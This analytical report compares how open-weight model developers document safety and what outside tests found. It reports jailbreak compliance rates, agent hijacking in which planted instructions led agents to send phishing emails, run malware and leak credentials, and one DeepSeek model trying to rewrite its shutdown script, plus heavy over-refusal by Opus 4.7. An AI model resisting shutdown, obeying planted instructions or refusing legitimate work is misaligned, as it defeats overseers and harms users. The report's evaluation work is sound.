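OpenAI's third category was AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to do AI research. It tested only the ordinary version of gpt-oss in this category because it judged that the models were not close to High and that a little extra training was unlikely to change that. The models scored two points below o4-mini at reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's staff.

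Wallace and colleagues described their method only in general terms, to avoid giving attackers instructions, and did not release the retrained weights. The larger limitation is that the results date from mid-2025. OpenAI's best training methods probably exceeded what most attackers could manage at the time, so the tests were demanding then. But the weights will still be available when attackers have better methods and stronger models to generate training data. OpenAI acknowledged that its cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds, because better tools could raise the model's scores.

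### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI brought in three outside parties. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested the retrained model using automated benchmarks and manual attacks. It found that the model was less reliable than o3 and had less depth. SecureBio also reviewed the retraining method, as did the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

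The method reviewers had not yet seen results for gpt-oss. METR received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts and preliminary results from the same method applied to o4-mini. The reviewers then had a question session of about an hour with OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI asked for recommendations on catastrophic risk and on ways to draw out or measure dangerous capabilities, limited to those it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

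The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked urgent. METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI counts 9 of METR's as adopted, while METR counts 8, five of them urgent, and says a sixth urgent request was only partly met. By either count, OpenAI adopted about half of METR's recommendations, including most of those METR thought mattered. The changes were substantial. For example, OpenAI added the protocols with deliberate errors to the training data, fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, and created a new troubleshooting test from material that isn't online.

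OpenAI also published its reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations. One was to give the model several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little further gain. A reviewer also recommended that OpenAI stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model is High, because it is an imperfect measure of real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI kept the test, saying it provided a signal nothing else did.

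That disagreement affects the central finding. Before gpt-oss, o3 had scored above the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. The decision that o3 was below High, and that a retrained gpt-oss with similar scores was too, therefore depended heavily on that one test. The new TroubleshootingBench further supported the decision, since o3 also scored below the experts on it.

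METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for calling a model High, including which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it makes the decision through a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers can therefore see the scores but have to trust OpenAI that gpt-oss stayed below the thresholds.

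METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed and approved its account before publication. METR said its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper. METR was therefore less independent than a journal referee. But OpenAI received METR's comments before the weights were public, while the *Nature* referees who prompted DeepSeek to add safety details were reviewing a model that anyone could already download.

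OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss*, described the company's reviewed method as a step towards "new safety standards for open-weight models". OpenAI's main releases in autumn 2026, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, are hosted models, so gpt-oss is still the best guide to how the company documents open ones. The open models Google released in April 2026, eight months after gpt-oss, show little sign of a new standard.

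### Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, five months before gpt-oss. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) has a short passage on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google tested the models' knowledge of these weapons because Gemma 3 had become better at science and mathematics. It used multiple-choice questions, with its own set for the biological, radiological and nuclear topics and a method from outside researchers for chemistry. It concluded that the models' knowledge "is low".

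Google gave no score, number of questions or human comparison, so a reader can't tell whether "low" means close to guessing or just below a specialist. Multiple-choice recall was a reasonable test for a model of this strength, because recall is easier than diagnosing a failed experiment, and a model that does badly at it is unlikely to be much use in a laboratory. But Google did not report testing a modified version or asking outsiders to check the result. The report also has nothing on cyberattacks, although Google had published capture-the-flag scores in *Gemma 2* (2024).

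Google DeepMind released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026). The family has five sizes, the largest with about 31 billion parameters. Google wrote in the model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". It gave no numbers for the results, but reported "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety and "minimal policy violations" for all sizes. The policies cover sexual content, hate speech, harassment, child abuse material and dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or giving instructions that could cause real-world harm.

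Google tested the models without safety filters, which is the right choice for downloadable weights, whereas DeepSeek's best figures for R1 were for its filtered service. But "minimal" could mean one violation in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and Google didn't describe testing a retrained version.

Google publishes much more about its hosted models. The separate *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* applies Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework to one of them. The framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds beyond which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. It covers weapons information, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and includes exploratory work on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If Gemma 4 went through the same evaluations, Google has results in these areas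 that it could have published, but the claim may refer only to the content-safety tests.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) followed in July, about three months after the weights. It repeats the general results and adds that Google balances "development speed with targeted safety testing" while upholding the commitments in its framework. This may mean that Google compared Gemma 4 with the thresholds and found it below them. Outsiders cannot check this, just as they cannot check the frontier-risk evaluation that DeepSeek reportedly kept private. Google also said it remains committed to monitoring downstream use of its models, which is hard when a copy runs on someone's own computer.

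The lack of figures matters more for Gemma 4 than it would have for Gemma 3. Google DeepMind reported that the largest Gemma 3 scored 42.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the largest Gemma 4 scored 84.3%. The rating on the programming site Codeforces rose from 110 to 2150. Part of the gain comes from Gemma 4 reasoning before it answers, which Google did not use for the Gemma 3 scores. Google said it tested Gemma 3's knowledge of weapons because the model had improved in science, and by that logic Gemma 4 needed the test more.

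OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% on the same science questions without tools, similar to Gemma 4's score. The two models came out eight months apart, and only OpenAI published what its model could do in biology or cybersecurity. This doesn't show that Gemma 4 is as risky as gpt-oss, because the developers ran the tests themselves and a science benchmark is a poor guide to danger. Google wrote that it shares models only when it is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks, but the Gemma 4 documents don't include the assessment behind that confidence.

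### Meta's Llama 4 and its return to open weights

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its model card lists three critical risks: child safety, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. For weapons, Meta wrote that it had used expert-designed tests to assess whether the model could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out an attack, but the card does not report the results. For cyberattacks, Meta considered which abilities an attacker would need, built challenges to test for them, and concluded that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes, though it published no scores to support this.

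This puts Llama 4's documentation somewhere between Gemma 4's and gpt-oss's. Meta named the dangers it had looked for and stated a conclusion about cyberattacks, but it didn't show how hard the challenges were or how close the model came to solving them. Like OpenAI, Meta told developers to deploy the model with guardrails of their choosing, not on its own. It offered separate filtering models for this, as Alibaba did with Qwen3Guard.

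Meta then became less consistent about releasing weights. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes a year in which the company mixed open and proprietary releases. It returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI also used for gpt-oss. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta's engineers cut the memory the model needs from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, so it runs on a personal computer with a single consumer graphics card.

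Muse Glimmer can run on a home computer, out of reach of the data-centre controls that NTIA thought possible for the largest models. Its safety documentation therefore matters more, because whatever testing Meta did before release is about the only check there will be. Smaller models are usually less capable, which makes their documentation less important, but Gemma 4 shows how much a model of about this size can do.

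Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published an essay on the same day, arguing for wide distribution of advanced AI. According to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026), the essay's policy proposals include sharing intermediate versions of models with the US government during training. Officials could then test a model long before release, which a model card doesn't allow. But as with China's filing system, the public wouldn't see the results unless Meta or the government published them.

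Meta also said it planned to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark, its more advanced model, within weeks, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. There would be more reason to run a retraining test like OpenAI's on a stronger model, because an attacker could unlock more capability.

### NVIDIA's Nemotron models

The model cards for NVIDIA's 2025 Nemotron models come with four short forms, on bias, explainability, safety and security, and privacy. The safety form covers matters such as intended use and licence restrictions. It's useful to a company's lawyers or purchasing staff, but it doesn't measure how much the model could help an attacker.

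On 4 June 2026, NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a much more powerful model in the line. It has 550 billion parameters and uses about 55 billion at a time. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* (2026) recommends it for AI agents, complicated instructions and reasoning over very large documents and codebases. In the technical report, NVIDIA presented it as matching the accuracy of Chinese open models, including GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, while running considerably faster.

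NVIDIA listed safety among the tasks it used in the later stages of training, alongside reasoning, coding and agent work. DeepSeek similarly mentioned alignment data in its V3.2 report. NVIDIA's statement shows that it tried to influence how the model responds to harmful requests, but not how well the training worked or how much of it would survive further training by a customer or an attacker. This matters particularly for Nemotron, which NVIDIA offers to companies as a base for building their own agents.

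The table below compares the models whose developers' safety tests are described above. It leaves out Nemotron 3 Ultra and Muse Glimmer because the evidence on them covers training and release plans, not testing.

| Model | Harmful answers | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Tampering evaluation | Outside reviewers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Scores by category | Scores, with expert comparisons | Scores | Biology and cybersecurity | METR, SecureBio, Daniel Kang |
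| Llama 4 (April 2025) | General statements | Tests described, no results | Conclusion, no scores | None | None |
| Gemma 3 (March 2025) | General statements | "Low" knowledge, no scores | None | None | None |
| Gemma 4 (April 2026) | General statements | None | None | None | None |

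## How large is the gap when both countries are counted the same way?

Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss with DeepSeek-V4 makes the gap between the two countries look huge. Comparing Google's Gemma 4 with Moonshot's Kimi K2 makes it look reversed, because Moonshot published safety figures for K2 within weeks and Google gave none for Gemma 4. Four reviews avoid relying on a single pair of models by applying the same rule to many. However, one covers only Chinese companies, and the other three rank or describe models without comparing the two countries, so readers have to do some of the sorting by country themselves.

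### A count of 857 Chinese releases

The lowest figure for Chinese disclosure comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The main numbers below are from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story.

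| What the researchers found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result they could match to the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The 22 and the 13 come from subtraction. SemiAnalysis reported 31 releases with a matching result, nine of them in time for launch, which leaves 22 that were not. It also reported 813 releases with no disclosure, which leaves 13 in neither group. For those 13, the company must have disclosed something about safety that the researchers couldn't tie to a test of that particular model, perhaps a general statement about safety training or a score for a whole product line.

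Even among the 31 models with results, about 70% got them only after launch, as DeepSeek-R1 did.

The 3.6% also depends on what counts as a release. Nine companies are unlikely to have built 857 separate models in under six years, an average of 95 each, so the total almost certainly includes many sizes and versions of the same model. If each model came in five versions, there would be about 171 model families. The share of families with at least one documented version would be 18% if the 31 documented releases all belonged to different families, but still 3.6% if they came in complete sets of five. Counting versions therefore makes disclosure look rarer only where a developer tests one version and publishes nothing on the others. Developers in both countries do this. OpenAI, for example, ran its retraining test only on the larger gpt-oss model.

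A count by version also gives the most weight to the companies that release the most versions. Alibaba releases its Qwen models in many sizes, so its documentation practices affect the total more than those of a company that releases one big model at a time.

The 3.6% figure has other limits as a measure of current practice. The count goes back to 2021, before most developers anywhere published safety results and well before the Chinese firms' December 2024 commitments. A count starting in January 2025 would better show whether the firms kept those commitments. Reuters described the sample as model releases, not open-weight releases, so it may include hosted models. Companies could also have tested models without publishing the results, as DeepSeek reportedly did.

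The biggest limitation of the comparison is that nobody has calculated an American figure by applying the same rule to Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. The result might be lower than people expect. Gemma 4 comes in five sizes, and Google's phrase "minimal policy violations" would probably not count as a published test result. gpt-oss comes in two sizes, both with scores. The rate for these two families would then be two out of seven, and adding more small models without their own scores would lower it. The American rate would probably still be higher than China's, but the size of the gap can't be worked out from the 3.6% alone.

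### Ten popular model families, sorted by country

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* allows a fairer comparison because it checks American and Chinese models against the same list. Using Hugging Face's download figures as of 15 October 2025, it picks the ten organisations with the most downloads that had released a foundation model that year. It then reviews the documentation for each organisation's most downloaded model, treating different sizes of a model as one family to avoid the problem of counting versions.

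The researchers looked for five safeguards that matter especially for downloadable models:

- **Safety-related data curation:** keeping dangerous material out of the training data, or otherwise choosing data for safety.
- **Tamper-resistant training:** training meant to make a model's safeguards hard to remove.
- **Tampering evaluations:** tests like OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss.
- **Staged deployment:** giving limited access before releasing the weights, so that problems show up while the developer can still change its plans.
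- **Provenance methods:** watermarks and other ways to identify a model and trace what others have built from it.

They graded each entry only by length, from no mention to a dedicated section or paper. The results for the first and third safeguards are below. For the other three, every family's entry was "no mention".

| Model family | Developer | Country | Safety-related data curation | Tampering evaluation |
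|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Google | US | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | US | Paragraph | Dedicated paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | US | Paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | US | Dedicated section | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | US | Paragraph | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | China | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | No mention | No mention |
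| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | China | No mention | No mention |
| Llada-8B | Renmin University group | China | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | South Korea | No mention | No mention |

All five American developers mentioned safety-related data curation, compared with one of the four Chinese developers. If the six mentions had been spread at random among the nine developers, all five American developers would have had one about 5% of the time, so the difference is probably not just luck. But this result is fragile, because a single sentence on data curation in the GLM-4.5 report would have raised that chance to 17%.

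The Chinese record also varies by company. The researchers separately checked a group of image and video generators, two of them Chinese. Alibaba's report on its Wan2.x video models had one to three sentences on safety-related data curation, and Tencent's report on HunyuanVideo had none. Across both groups, two of six Chinese model families had any mention of such curation, and both were Alibaba's. The second group included no American developer for comparison.

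Readers can't learn much about a safeguard from a mention of it. The researchers noted that some of the paragraph-length entries, all of which are American, described later safety training, not filtering of the original training data. This matters because a model learns most of its knowledge from the original data, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. In research the team reviewed, filtering out material on biological threats substantially reduced what models knew about them, and one method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Yet OpenAI's data filtering for gpt-oss seems to have achieved little. The researchers couldn't compare such cases closely, partly because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

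The American lead in the tampering column comes entirely from the paper by Wallace and colleagues on gpt-oss. No other developer in either country reported a tampering evaluation.

The three empty columns probably reflect the state of the research more than either country's practices. Tamper-resistant training, for instance, doesn't yet work well. Outside testers have undone the best methods with a few hundred steps of further training, and they estimated that even an attack needing thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Watermarks have a similar weakness, since ordinary changes such as compressing a model or training it further can make them undetectable. A developer that omits these methods from its report may have nothing useful to describe. The absence of staged deployment is harder to excuse this way, because giving a small group early access is an established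 practice.

The researchers offered the table as a reference, not a scorecard, and warned that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. They suggested three explanations for the gaps: developers aren't using these methods, are using them without documenting it, or the methods aren't good enough yet.

The choice of safeguards also affects the comparison. The table omits ordinary tests of harmful answers, which apply equally to hosted models. DeepSeek-R1's row is therefore blank, although DeepSeek had published its long set of safety results in *Nature* four weeks before the date of the download figures. The table also does not count companion models that filter harmful text, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and similar models from IBM and NVIDIA. The selection rule also left out Meta, Moonshot and MiniMax. Meta's absence probably makes the American side look worse, because its Llama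 4 card at least described tests for weapons and cyberattacks, although those tests would not have counted under any of the five headings.

### RAND's review of 37 families

A larger and more recent review suggests that thorough testing is rare everywhere. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), which the research organisation RAND published in May, argued that most existing tests suit closed models and miss the particular risks of open ones. It proposed a set of "proportional evaluation" approaches and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met the four criteria numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

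At least 19 families therefore failed all four criteria, and no more than 17 met some but not all. Only one family met all four, so being American did not guarantee a pass. That family is most likely gpt-oss, because no other popular family had a tampering evaluation in the October 2025 count. If so, no other developer had matched it by April 2026, about eight months after its release.

RAND's review isn't fully independent of *Open Technical Problems*. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, worked on both, so the two teams probably had similar ideas about what good testing involves. But they looked at different numbers of models and different periods, and almost every developer fell short in both.

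### Safety words on 500 model cards

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* has the largest sample that includes both countries. It covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. The researchers searched each model's card for words based on a list of AI risks from NIST, the US standards agency. When they used software to group cards with similar text, the groups largely matched the developers.

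The results don't show a consistent national gap. Safety wording was denser on Meta's and Google's cards than on Alibaba's, but two companies can't represent all American developers. Versions of both DeepSeek and gpt-oss appeared among the sparsely documented models and among the better documented ones. If nationality determined how developers write their cards, DeepSeek's should have clustered near Alibaba's and gpt-oss's near Google's.

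The search terms are also a poor guide to testing. The researchers counted a card under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks if it contained any word beginning with "capabilit", and under information security if it contained "capabilities" or "availability". A card that mentioned a model's "reasoning capabilities" would count under both. These were the two most common categories, with 256 and 288 cards respectively, probably in part because both matched "capabilities". "Synthetic" was on the list for obscene and abusive content, so a card that mentioned synthetic training data could count there. Longer cards contain more of these accidental matches, so some of the difference between Google and Alibaba may come from length alone.

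Safety-specific fields appeared on 376 of the 500 cards, or 75%, compared with SemiAnalysis's 3.6%. The gap probably has more to do with different definitions than with the inclusion of American models. A card's risk field can contain just a standard disclaimer, whereas SemiAnalysis looked for a test result that it could match to the model.

Rules on use don't split clearly by country either. The researchers found an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with a model, on 106 of the 500 cards. Meta builds such a policy into its Llama licence, Google publishes one for Gemma, and DeepSeek attaches restrictions to some of its models. Alibaba has a usage policy on its website, but its model cards don't refer to it. Alibaba mostly uses the Apache 2.0 licence, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and the researchers argued that the rights it grants are too broad to allow such restrictions.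 Companies in either country give up some legal control over users when they choose that licence.

### Grades for whole companies

Two well-known indices rate companies rather than individual models, and they place Chinese firms differently. In the December 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored clearly higher than three Chinese firms (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) and two American ones (xAI and Meta). The same month, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scored how much companies disclosed about building and releasing their main models. IBM came first by a wide margin, DeepSeek scored about the same as Meta, Alibaba scored a little lower, and xAI scored below both Chinese firms. Neither index is a good measure of open-weight documentation. Anthropic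 led the safety grades without having released an open-weight language model, and OpenAI's grade mostly reflects its hosted products.

### What remains without OpenAI

Removing one developer at a time from the ten-family comparison shows which national differences depend on a single company. Apart from OpenAI's gpt-oss, none of the American families (four others) or the four Chinese ones mentions tampering evaluations, tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or provenance. OpenAI therefore accounts for the whole American lead outside data curation.

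All five American companies mentioned data curation, but only Alibaba did among the four Chinese developers. The American lead therefore doesn't depend on any one American company, and leaving out Alibaba would widen it. This is the best evidence of a national difference in the four reviews, but the difference is modest. At its smallest, it is a few sentences in Google's Gemma 3 report compared with none in Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5.

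Dangerous-capability evaluations follow much the same pattern, although none of the four reviews counted them by country. American developers were more likely to say they had run these evaluations, but only OpenAI published scores.

Most of the gap in checkable evidence therefore comes from one American release. IBM is the other American developer that stands out. It has the longest account of data curation in the ten-family comparison and the top transparency score, but it reported no tampering evaluation for Granite 3.3.

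## What do outside tests show where documentation is missing?

Since September 2025, several outside groups have tested Chinese open-weight models whose developers published little or nothing about safety. They found that these models comply with dangerous requests far more readily than leading American ones, a weakness the thin documentation did not reveal. But nearly all the American models in the comparisons were hosted products, so the tests are much weaker evidence that Chinese open-weight models are less safe than American open-weight ones.

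### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing body within the standards agency NIST. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported the first results on 30 September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) on 19 benchmarks, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

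R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines instead of using the developers' services. That can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, since OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of the other three American models.

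DeepSeek's own tests support the finding, with 86% of the bare R1's answers unsafe under jailbreak. A US agency and DeepSeek used different questions, but both found that R1 models have little resistance to jailbreaks.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone plants instructions in an email, website or code file that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

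### Tests that measured only capability

CAISI's next two evaluations of Chinese models did not cover safeguards. In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released a month earlier. The evaluation covered the model's abilities, political censorship and popularity. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than gpt-oss, also an open model, on one of the two cybersecurity benchmarks, CVE-Bench (50.5 to 42.2), and lower on the other, Cybench (40.0 to 49.5).

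The other evaluation covered DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) ran the model on its own cloud servers and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that weren't public. V4 solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

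CAISI's evaluation therefore corrected DeepSeek's account of what V4 could do, but did not address the safety tests missing from DeepSeek's report. CAISI provided a little of the missing safety evidence in July, when it used V4 as a comparison model in its tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), so people could download the model for a month before the results appeared. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* lists the developer's own results next to the government's and notes that Z.ai reported no benchmark results for cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards.

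CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers, in the compressed format that Z.ai appears to use for its customers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. The safeguards tests compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and recent versions of Claude Opus. The American models had the filters that ordinary customers get, while GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models had no added filters.

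The results were mixed:

- **Malicious cyber requests:** CAISI wrote 30 single-message requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- **Developing exploits:** CAISI gave the model 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws, with up to 300 turns for each. GLM-5.2 never refused.
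- **Sensitive biology questions:** GLM-5.2 answered at a much higher rate than the American models, and in more detail, but at a lower rate than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded how fully the model answered, not whether the answers were correct.
- **Agent hijacking:** None of the publicly available attacks worked. Against attacks that CAISI developed automatically, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the American closed ones.

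The first two results show how much the wording of a refusal test matters. GLM-5.2 would have looked fairly safe if Z.ai had published only a refusal rate on openly malicious questions, the kind of test DeepSeek and Moonshot published in 2025. But the model never refused the longer technical tasks, which had no overtly malicious framing.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, about level with Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. But it was well behind the best closed models. On ExploitBench, which scores progress towards a working exploit for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the milestones, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57.2% with its filters turned off.

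### Kimi K3, before the weights were out

Most outside tests come after release, but CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published joint results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before its weights were due to be released. The testers said that the way K3 was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

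The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier than a real attack.

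K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. The institutes published this finding while Moonshot could still have delayed releasing the weights, but the company released them openly.

### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

In August 2026, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive-cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks, which involve knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which drew on TechCrunch's reporting, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. SaferAI judged it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both areas. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

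CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refuses most malicious cyber requests. SaferAI's result probably differs because its tasks were closer to the exploit-development tasks in CAISI's tests than to the blunt questions. The Next Web doesn't report how many tasks SaferAI used, or whether it ran downloaded weights or used Z.ai's service, so the zero is less precise than it appears.

The failed benchmark on Opus 4.7 also shows a problem with comparing capability this way, because a tester who can't get past a model's refusals learns little about what it could do. CAISI avoided this by running its capability tests on versions of the American models with their filters turned off. Without that kind of access, a tester can easily end up comparing one model's ability with another's refusals.

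Refusals hinder defenders too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after the OpenAI break-in, when American models refused to help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

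### Why refusal rates say little about downloaded weights

A refusal rate measures the model as its developer released it, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, as OpenAI did in its tampering evaluation of gpt-oss. CAISI described its safeguards results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on misuse because it had tested only prompting, and had not tried any version with the refusals removed.

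The same is true of American models. The results that OpenAI and Google reported on harmful answers from gpt-oss and Gemma 4 don't show how either model will respond to someone who has trained it to stop refusing. If an attacker trained both R1-0528 and gpt-oss this way, any gap between their refusal rates would mostly disappear, and the attacker could use whatever knowledge each model contains.

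Refusals still matter for people who use the model unmodified, including those who lack the skill to retrain it and those who use it through a hosting company. A hosted model's refusals aren't fully reliable either. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work on many kinds of harmful request, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But those companies can still fix the flaws, while UK AISI notes that developers permanently lose that option once the weights are public.

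For an open model, it is more useful to know what the model can do once it has stopped refusing. Tampering evaluations measure this most directly, but none of these outside testers reported one. The exploit-development results come close, because GLM-5.2 and K3 attempted the tasks without anyone having to remove their safeguards. The models' biology results are less informative, because CAISI did not check whether GLM-5.2's answers were accurate.

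### Tests that still count after the download

Agent hijacking differs from jailbreaking because the victim is the person running the model. A company that installs DeepSeek to handle its email has no reason to remove the model's resistance to planted instructions. The 12-to-1 difference in hijacking between R1-0528 and the American models is therefore more relevant to someone choosing a model to download than the 94% and 8% jailbreak rates. GLM-5.2's better results suggest that at least one Chinese developer had improved its models' resistance to hijacking by mid-2026.

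The same reasoning applies to tests of whether a model resists its operator's control. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, the safety organisation that worked with Z.ai on its risk framework, to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a version of V4 Pro. Concordia published the assessment in November 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them.

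For anyone who downloads the model, the 40% figure is the relevant one. ChinaTechNews doesn't give the number of runs, so it isn't clear how reliable the two percentages are. If they are exact, there were at least 25 runs of each kind, and with only 25, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. There is no result for another company's model, so DeepSeek can't be ranked on this behaviour. Concordia's client stood to benefit from a good result and got a bad one, so the assessors probably weren't favouring it.

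The findings appeared about a week before DeepSeek adopted a release policy that requires tests without guardrails. They are also a substantial safety result for V4, whose technical report included none.

### Almost no American open models

The table shows which tests included an American open-weight model and which looked at safeguards.

| Test | Chinese model | Access | American open model in the comparison | Safeguards or behaviour tested |
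|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Downloaded weights | gpt-oss | Jailbreaks and hijacking |
| CAISI, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Not stated | gpt-oss | None |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's own servers | None | None |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights | None | Refusals, jailbreaks and hijacking |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hosted, before the weights were public | None | Refusals in cyber tasks |
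| SaferAI, August 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Not reported | None reported | Refusals in cyber and biology |
| Concordia AI, November 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | With and without guardrails | None reported | Shutdown |

gpt-oss is the only American open model in these outside tests, and only CAISI's September 2025 evaluation could have compared its safeguards with a Chinese model's. NIST's announcement gives one combined jailbreak figure for the American models, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss did. The 12-to-1 hijacking result refers to American "frontier" models, which may not include gpt-oss.

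By July 2026, CAISI could also have tested Gemma 4 or Nemotron 3 Ultra. Including either would have shown whether an American open model also complies with exploit development requests that aren't openly malicious.

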